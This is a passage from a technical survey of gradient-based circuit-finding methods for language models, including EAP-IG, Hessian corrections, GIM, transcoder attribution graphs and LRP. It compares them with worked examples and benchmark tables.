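Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as the output measure, because the divergence usually has a nonzero gradient on a blended prompt.

### How many steps, and how much they helped

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral, and used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Hanna and colleagues tried 1 to 50 steps on three tasks, found that faithfulness hardly changed beyond three steps, and settled on five. They suggest that fewer steps are enough either because a matched prompt is much closer to the original than a black image is to a photograph, or because finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral.

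They tested circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks, measuring how much of the gap between the model's original and counterfactual performance each circuit recovered. The benefit of EAP-IG varied a great deal:

- On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP missed an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG found that edge.
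- In naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, a 2,000-edge circuit from EAP-IG with the KL divergence was fully faithful. EAP's circuit of that size was about half as faithful.
- EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 in naming a capital's country, and by about 0.1 for small circuits on greater-than.
- On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patches passed 0.8.

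There is only mixed evidence that EAP-IG does better than EAP because it estimates the effects of patching more accurately. Its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the differences were tiny compared with the errors. Its scores correlated more closely with the real effects (above 0.8 on every task), yet EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 edges, which seems to have been enough for it to outperform EAP.

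At Nanda's suggestion, Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler method that averages just two gradients, one from the original run and one from the counterfactual run. It did almost as well as EAP-IG, which beat it only on subject-verb agreement. In the small network, the two gradients for $x_1$ are 3 and 1. Their average gives the exact answer, but only because $h_1$ switches off exactly halfway between the two runs. Much of the improvement over EAP may therefore come from including the counterfactual gradient rather than from following the path between the runs.

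### Moving the activations instead

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) integrated gradients along a path through the activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, plus an error term. For a node with activation $a$ on the original prompt, they kept that prompt fixed and averaged the gradient at ten points between $a$ and $a'$, the node's activation on a matching prompt. When they had no matching prompt, they set $a'$ to zero, the usual baseline for integrated gradients.

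If only one node moves, completeness guarantees that enough steps will give the exact effect of patching it, but each node then needs its own set of passes. Marks and colleagues instead shared passes among all nodes that don't depend on one another, such as the features of one MLP layer. If those features move together, their scores add up to the effect of patching the whole layer, but a single feature's score can differ from the effect of patching that feature alone. The number of passes still grows with the number of layers and the number of steps.

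In Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, they found plain attribution patching accurate for most features. It underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also found it poor, and the ten steps improved those estimates considerably. On subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. Both kinds of circuit used the same scoring method, so the comparison is evidence for using features rather than neurons, but little evidence about integrated gradients. The feature circuits also included the autoencoders' error terms, and removing the residual-stream ones severely disrupted the model.

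Hanna and colleagues adapted this design to ordinary edges and found it about as faithful as EAP-IG, but slower. Software by Joseph Miller and colleagues, which moves the activations of all components at once, did worse than EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

### A common benchmark

These comparisons all used small models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared circuit-finding methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

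For each method, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out the parts working against the answer can outperform the full model. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and lower is better. Circuits score well on CMD when they behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

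| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path in the embeddings | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path in the activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The means cover eleven combinations of model and task. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve for finding the edges of a known circuit in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain it.

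Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with the path in the embeddings is the best method on average. The integrated-gradients steps raise CPR by two thirds but barely affect CMD, and this version did slightly worse than EAP on the known circuit. CPR, unlike CMD, depends on the sign of each score, so the steps may help mainly by separating edges that support the answer from edges that oppose it.

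Patching each edge directly scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random. This may be partly because the method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. Even a perfect estimate of activation patching would have this limitation.

### Adding the second-order term

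The Taylor expansion behind attribution patching has a next term. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to $a$, called the Hessian,

$$m(a') = m(a) + \nabla m(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

For $m(a) = a^2$ and a step from 3 to 0, the first-order estimate was −9. The second-order term adds 9 and gives the true value, 0. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds this term to attribution patching. Differentiating the single number $\nabla m\cdot\delta$ once more gives the product $H\delta$. This takes one extra backward pass and avoids building $H$, which would be enormous.

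The size of the new term relative to the old one also serves as a warning sign. Zhang and Wang call it the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla m\cdot\delta|}.$$

A reliability score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on indirect object identification, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The estimate had a reliability score of 1.32, and the correction raised it to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. The score is only moderately good at detecting poor estimates in general. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms.

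For large changes, one correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each, which reduces their bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One Hessian step | Five Hessian steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
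|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Five Hessian steps and ten gradient steps both take ten backward passes per head. With the number of passes equal, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the Hessian steps did better on the other two by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. Second derivatives are therefore about as useful as extra points on the path.

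The argument for using the Hessian depends more on large models. Moving each of Llama's 1,024 heads separately through ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Zhang and Wang compute the Hessian corrections for all heads together, so a single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. They object that EAP-IG, which also moves everything together, mixes each component's effect with its interactions. Their shortcut seems to have the same problem. If $\delta$ contains the changes in every head, one head's share of $H\delta$ includes its interactions with changes in all the others, even though patching that head alone would leave the others unchanged.

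With enough steps, integrated gradients for a single head must converge on the real effect of patching it, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. The remaining error is unexplained. Either the gradient changes too abruptly for 35 steps to capture, or the estimates and the patches don't measure quite the same thing.

### What curvature can and cannot predict

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is useless for predicting the error, though it takes less compute to calculate. The second derivative of the output with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Most of the error arises later in the network, as other components respond to the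 patch. Zhang and Wang argue that this is why AtP* and Edin and colleagues' GIM, described below, fall short, but neither method relies on the second derivative of an activation function.

The Hessian also describes only the neighbourhood of one point. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In the small network, the correction for $x_1$ is 0 and the estimate stays at −6. The reliability score is also 0, which would mean the estimate is perfectly reliable, although it is wrong. Dividing the change into steps helps, but with a Hessian of zero the method reduces to integrated gradients.

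Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume second derivatives that change smoothly along the path. The smoothed activation functions of current language models meet that condition, as does softmax. Saturation can still defeat a single correction. In the earlier example of a head that switches its attention from one word to another, the input of a sigmoid fell from 8 to −2 and the attention weight fell by 0.88:

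| Method | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.003 |
| One Hessian step | 0.02 |
| Five Hessian steps | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.93 |

The reliability score here is 5, so it does raise the alarm, although a single correction recovers almost none of the missing effect.

Zhang and Wang also compared their method with integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee published in 2021. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients to its own scores to measure how pairs of inputs interact. As a correction to attribution patching, it did worse than their method on all nine combinations, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. Zhang and Wang explain that it gives $\delta^\top H\delta$ a weight of ¼, where the Taylor expansion needs ½. But for a single component, applying integrated gradients twice also produces an averaged-gradient term,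 which supplies the other ¼. Integrated Hessians therefore seems to have done worse because only part of its formula was used, and this shouldn't count against it as a way to measure interactions between inputs.

### Estimating joint effects

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, dropped the aim of estimating single patches. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering the attention score of one position shifts the weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score is

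$$s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

which is zero when all the positions that receive attention contribute equally. For a single patch, zero is the right answer. It is misleading for someone who is about to remove everything outside a circuit, because removing both positions would matter.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, keeps EAP's formula but changes the backward pass in three ways. It computes the softmax gradient as if the attention were spread more evenly, so that the differences $g_j - g_k$ no longer cancel. It treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant, as Nanda had suggested for the residual stream. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations.

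Halving corrects a kind of double counting. If a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, their product at $x = 3$ is 180, but gradient times input gives 360. Halving that gives 180, as do integrated gradients and the Hessian correction, which both need additional passes. Halving needs none, but it is exact only when both factors are proportional to $x$ and the counterfactual is zero. Edin and colleagues concede that it is too coarse for a component that affects the query more than the key.

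On the MIB benchmark, GIM raised the mean CPR to 2.13, from 1.56 for EAP-IG, while its CMD was about the same. Zhang and Wang later tested their own method on six of the eleven combinations. They didn't include GIM in that comparison, but Edin and colleagues' results cover the same six:

| Model and task (CPR) | EAP | EAP-IG | Five Hessian steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
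| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

The two groups ran their tests separately, and their figures for EAP on the last task differ (1.43 and 1.08), so small gaps mean little. But GIM ties in one row and leads in the other five. It is poor at estimating the effects of single patches, however. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured an error of 54.7% for GIM, three times that of plain attribution patching. A method can therefore find better circuits while estimating activation patching less accurately, which fits the weak results of real patching on the benchmark.

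### What was borrowed and what was new

Circuit researchers openly borrowed integrated gradients. Hanna et al. and Marks et al. both cite Sundararajan et al., who traced the method to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 cost-sharing rule in economics. Hanna et al. don't cite the versions for hidden units, such as conductance (2018) or the extension in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). Their combination of a path in the embeddings with the total change in an activation appears to be new, but unlike conductance, it doesn't satisfy completeness.

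GIM also draws heavily on attribution research. Edin and colleagues credit the halving to a version of LRP for transformers by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, and note that an earlier version of LRP had already treated the normalization divisor as a constant. Only the change to the softmax gradient is their own. They tested the three changes by removing one at a time and using GIM to score input words. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the full method scored 0.59 on a measure of how much deleting the top-scoring words hurts the prediction. Removing the softmax change lowered the score to 0.53. Removing either borrowed change lowered it more, to 0.37 without the constant divisor and 0.09 without the halving.

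The second-order correction is closer to a rediscovery. Zhang and Wang cite Barak Pearlmutter's 1994 method for computing Hessian products, but they don't cite *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun and colleagues. The pruning score in that 1989 paper, $\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$, is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ for a single weight that goes to zero. Le Cun and colleagues used this term alone, while Zhang and Wang add it to a first-order term that is usually larger. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio between the two terms as a warning, which has no counterpart in the pruning formula.

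## Do attribution graphs linearize a transformer as relevance propagation does?

Extra gradients and second derivatives make the estimate of a patch's effect more accurate, but not exact. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a different approach, attribution graphs. They replaced or froze every nonlinear step between one feature and the next, so that each connection in the graph is exactly linear for a given prompt. LRP researchers had already been freezing two of these steps for three years.

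### Transcoders in place of MLP layers

Single neurons make poor nodes for a graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used give clearer features, but each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a circuit traced through an MLP layer with such features either becomes unmanageably large or mixes up what holds for one prompt with what holds in general.

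They used transcoders instead. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has a fixed encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a fixed decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. A feature's contribution to one in a later layer is then its activation, which depends on the prompt, times a weight that is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

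Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs on a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU passes on any value above a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Training reduces the squared error between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real MLP output and penalizes having many active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

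When the transcoder replaced all of its MLP layers, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made it fairly hard. Still, a substitute whose top prediction differs from the model's half of the time can't explain the model by itself, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt.

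### Building the graph

For one prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder features. At each layer and position, add an error node equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's version of it.
3. Hold the attention patterns, denominators and errors constant from here on.
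4. Pick a target, which is an active feature or an output logit. Run a backward pass from it with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs.
5. Multiply the resulting gradient at each earlier feature by that feature's activation. This is the edge from that feature to the target. Go back to step 4 with the next target.

After step 3, the corrected substitute reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

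Let $h_t$ be the pre-activation of feature $t$, meaning the total that arrives at it before JumpReLU. The edge from a feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s},$$

with the stop-gradients in place. The weight adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and through attention heads. It excludes routes through other features, which have edges of their own.

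Suppose the encoder of $t$ reads one direction of the residual stream, after a normalization that divides by 2. The embedding of the current word contributes 1 along that direction. A feature at the same position has an activation of 3 and writes 2 per unit of activation, so it contributes 6. A feature at an earlier position has an activation of 4. A head attends to that position with a weight of 0.5 and turns each unit it moves into 1.5 along the direction, so this feature contributes 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. The error node contributes −2. The total is 8, and dividing by 2 gives a pre-activation of 4. Each edge is one of these contributions divided by 2, so the four edges are 0.5, 3, 1.5 and −1, which also add up to 4.

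This works for any active feature, apart from biases, because every step between the sources and the target is now linear. If the earlier feature went to zero and the frozen quantities stayed fixed, $h_t$ would fall by exactly 1.5. In the real model, the head might then attend to another position, and the denominator would change.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the result with a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for the last three words feed into features that promote the letters D, A and G, and these feed into one that promotes "DAG". The graph shows almost no influence from the word "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph can't show because the method holds the attention pattern constant.

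The method takes far more compute than a single attribution score. A backward pass covers only one target, and about a hundred features are active at each token, so a complete graph for a 14-token sentence would take over a thousand passes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by computing edges only for the most influential features. The method also requires training the transcoder, which they estimate takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model of 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one of 9 billion.

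### How LRP handled normalization and attention

Gradient times input breaks down at a normalization layer, as a vector with two entries is enough to show. Let the output be $y = x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ for $x = (3, 4)$, so that the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{9}{125} = 0.128, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{12}{125} = -0.096.$$

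Multiplying the derivatives by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. These cancel because lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the output. If the denominator is held constant at 5, the derivatives are 0.2 and 0, and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that this happens at every normalization layer. The inputs together receive only a fraction

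$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}$$

of the relevance at the outputs, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common choice $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth gets through. In models like GPT-2, every logit depends on a last normalization layer, so gradient times input divides almost nothing among the entries of the final residual stream, however large the logit is.

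Freezing the denominator restores conservation, but it doesn't always make the scores better at predicting the effect of removing an input. In the example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.6. The frozen score predicts this, but gradient times input doesn't. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output by 0.4. Gradient times input is nearly right in this case, but the frozen score is 0. Kramár and colleagues found a similar trade-off for attribution patching.

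Ali and colleagues found a related problem in attention. A head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights depend on the same inputs. Gradient times input counts both dependencies, so the scores can add up to more or less than the relevance that arrived. They therefore treated the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as constants too, which turns the head into a linear layer, and applied the basic LRP rule:

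$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j).$$

This rule doesn't have to be programmed separately. Ali and colleagues applied it by putting a stop-gradient on the attention weights and the normalization denominators, then computing ordinary gradient times input.

Ali and colleagues tested the changes on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. In one test they started from an empty text, added words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the model became confident of the right class. On film reviews from SST-2, the area under the resulting curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with constant attention weights, 0.907 with constant denominators and 0.908 with both. On longer reviews from IMDB, constant attention weights alone made the result slightly worse, lowering the area from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the benefit in this test came from the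 constant denominators. Constant attention weights helped more when they removed the least relevant words from SST-2 reviews and measured how much the logits changed. The error was 1.78 with constant denominators alone and 1.56 with both.

### An edge is a relevance score

Steps 3 to 5 of the attribution graph procedure closely resemble the method of Ali and colleagues, which puts a stop-gradient on the attention patterns and normalization denominators, runs a backward pass, and multiplies by the activations. The resulting numbers are also the same. Suppose we start LRP at feature $t$ with a relevance equal to its pre-activation $h_t$, and pass it back to the earlier features with the basic rule. Everything on the way is linear, and in a linear network the basic rule equals gradient times input, so the relevance of an earlier feature $s$ is $a_s\,\partial h_t/\partial a_s$, which is the edge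 $A_{s\to t}$. The edges add up to $h_t$ because of LRP's conservation property, with the error nodes absorbing a share as biases do.

An attribution graph is in this sense a collection of short LRP explanations, one for each feature and logit. It also contains everything needed for a long one. If $t$ has relevance $R_t$ for some logit, the basic rule passes on

$$R_{s\leftarrow t} = \frac{A_{s\to t}}{h_t}\,R_t,$$

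so anyone with the graph can work back from the logit to the input words without running the model again.

The methods differ in how they handle the MLP layers. In an attribution graph, the backward pass for an edge stops at MLP outputs, and the nonlinear function is inside the nodes. LRP has to carry relevance through each neuron, usually with the identity rule, which gives a neuron's pre-activation the same relevance as its output. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that this rule, too, is gradient times input with a stop-gradient. The rule follows from writing the activation function as $g(z) = z\cdot[g(z)/z]$ and holding the bracket constant. Arras and colleagues also note that Ali and colleagues had applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, and that Oliver Eberle and colleagues were the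 first to run LRP through a complete transformer, in 2023.

Ameisen and colleagues mention that raw neurons can serve as nodes instead of transcoder features. In that case, the basic rule and the identity rule together would give each neuron the same total score as following the graph's edges back from the logit. The remaining difference is that LRP adds up everything that reaches a neuron in one backward pass, while the graph stores each connection separately. Storing connections separately lets a researcher see that one feature drives another, and it is also why the graph needs so many passes.

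Both approaches are limited to describing one prompt, since the frozen values come from that prompt. Researchers from five organizations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, have rebuilt attribution graphs for open models and describe them as traces of a single execution. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, error nodes accounted for so much that they hid the important connections. LRP on the original neurons has no reconstruction error, but its units are harder to interpret.

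### AttnLRP and the softmax

Treating attention weights as constant leaves out how they are computed. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to cover that computation. It kept the constant denominator and the identity rule for activation functions, but propagated relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, so they needed a rule for products. Their rule gives each factor half of the relevance, and Edin and colleagues later borrowed this halving for GIM. Gated MLP layers, found in models such as Llama, also multiply two activations together, so the half rule applies to them too. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, so an attribution graph needs no rule for the gate.

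For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues used a Taylor expansion at the actual attention scores. If $x_i$ is the score for position $i$, $s_i$ the attention weight that results from it and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

$$x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

Arras and colleagues' 2025 paper proves that this rule for the softmax is gradient times input. The rule doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero, which acts like a bias, and biases normally absorb relevance.

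The rule has the weaknesses of the gradient. If a head gives two positions scores of 2 and 0, and the weight on the first position, 0.88, has a relevance of 1, then the first score receives 0.24 and the bias absorbs the rest. With scores of 8 and 0, the head attends almost entirely to the first position, and its score receives only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues computed new attention weights exactly because of this saturation. The rule also depends on the absolute values of the scores, although only the differences between them affect the attention weights. Scores of 0 and −2 produce the same weights as 2 and 0, but the first score now receives nothing and the second receives 0.24.

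The treatment of normalization, however, agrees with that of Ali and colleagues, who had introduced it as an ad hoc rule. Achtibat and colleagues derived the rule from deep Taylor decomposition with the root at zero. At that point each output depends only on its own input, so that input gets all the relevance. Zero is far from any vector the layer normally receives, and the derivation has to discard or redistribute a large error term. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to freely chosen root points seems to apply here, so the experiments support the rule better than the derivation does.

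| Step | Attribution graph | LRP, Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization denominator | constant | constant | constant |
| Attention weights | constant | constant | get half the relevance |
| Softmax | left out | left out | gradient times input |
| MLP activation function | inside a transcoder feature | ordinary gradient | identity rule |

AttnLRP and attribution graphs assign different scores even to paths that both include. AttnLRP halves relevance each time it passes through an attention head to the head's values, so a path through three heads receives an eighth of the relevance it would if the attention weights were treated as constants.

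Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 28,600 sentences from Wikipedia, each cut off before a verb. They used each method to explain why a model preferred, for example, "is" to "are", and checked how high it ranked the verb's subject among the words. The table shows the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a perfect score is 1. ALTI-Logit, which Javier Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023, is a separate method that also holds attention weights and denominators constant. Like an attribution graph, it doesn't trace relevance back through MLP layers.

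| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Linearizing the model before computing gradient times input makes a large difference, since plain gradient times input is hardly better than chance. It is less clear whether to freeze the attention weights, because freezing them worked better in GPT-2 but worse in Llama, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. The subject of a verb is also only a proxy for what the model used, since the model could get the answer right partly from other words.

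### Pruning the graph

An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by giving each node a score for its influence on the output, including influence through other nodes:

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Give each output logit a score equal to its probability.
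4. Work backward. Each node passes its score to its sources in proportion to the shares from step 2, and a source adds up what it receives.
5. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

In symbols, node $t$ with score $I_t$ passes to node $s$ the amount

$$I_{s\leftarrow t} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|A_{s'\to t}|}\,I_t.$$

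Ameisen and colleagues compute all the scores at once with a matrix inverse, $B = (I-M)^{-1} - I$, where $M$ contains the shares and $I$ is the identity matrix. This equals $M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots$, a sum over routes of every length.

They describe this as a measure of influence, without comparing it to LRP. But the formula has the form of an LRP propagation rule, with absolute values in place of signed contributions. It also satisfies conservation, because each node passes on exactly what it received. So the scores that end up at word embeddings and error nodes, which have no incoming edges, add up to the logit probabilities from step 3.

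The feature from the earlier example, with edges of 0.5, 3, 1.5 and −1, shows the effect of the absolute values. If its score is 0.6, the two rules divide it like this:

| Source | Edge | Basic LRP rule | Pruning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Feature, same position | 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Feature, earlier position | 1.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Error node | −1 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
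| Sum | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With signed scores, an important source could score near zero because its positive and negative routes cancel. Taking absolute values prevents this and also keeps features that work against the answer, which ACDC tended to miss. The absolute score no longer shows whether a node supports or opposes the answer, but the signed edges in the finished graph still do.

The ranking of nodes may also be less specific to one answer than a signed ranking would be, because the pruning matrix has no negative entries. Sixt and his colleagues had shown that some LRP rules with the same property produce heat maps that hardly depend on the class. Attribution graphs contain many edges that skip layers, which should weaken the effect but may not remove it.

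With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. A transcoder with fewer active features also gives a smaller graph, so researchers can choose how much to prune. Lindsey and colleagues report that combining sparser transcoders with pruning worked best in tests on GPT-2. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

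### Who froze what first

LRP researchers first held part of a product constant when they were studying LSTMs, before they worked on transformers. LSTMs read a text one word at a time and use gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control how much information to keep. Each gate multiplies a signal, and LRP had no rule for that. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by scaling the signal. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, their rule gives 2 to the signal and 0 to the gate, while gradient times input would give 2 to each.

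The 2018 paper *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* adopted the 2017 rule for LSTM gates and described the gates as weights that change from one time step to the next. Attention weights also fit that description. Arras and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that treating attention weights as constants is the same as applying the 2017 rule, and Ali and colleagues had already cited the rule's use in LSTMs as a precedent.

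Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also froze attention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), but they started from the goal of reading algorithms off a model's weights. They separated each head into a part that determines where it attends and a part that determines what it moves. In their thought experiment, the model runs once to save its attention patterns, then runs again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. They expanded this function into a sum over paths, much as an attribution graph's weights add up routes through heads.

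Ali and colleagues' paper came out two months later, in February 2022. Circuit researchers therefore froze attention patterns in transformers slightly before LRP researchers did, though LRP researchers were first to take the more general step of freezing a gate. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of most of their analysis, noting that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a varying scale factor. Ali and colleagues introduced a rule that holds the denominator constant and proved what goes wrong otherwise. The transformer papers appeared too close together to have influenced each other much, and Elhage and colleagues said they weren't claiming that their conceptual points were new.

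Transcoders then filled the gap left by MLP layers. In May, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined them with sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Their graph of GPT-2 small is strictly linear apart from the attention patterns, so they could compute a node's effect without a linear approximation. Dunefsky and colleagues' paper followed in June. Ameisen and colleagues name these two papers as the work most similar to theirs. They say the core of their method is essentially the same as Dunefsky and colleagues', and list cross-layer features, error nodes and a more global pruning algorithm among their additions.

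### Explaining the attention patterns

Frozen attention can make an attribution graph useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graph doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

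Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this part in July 2025. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ and $v_j$ at the key position, the score is

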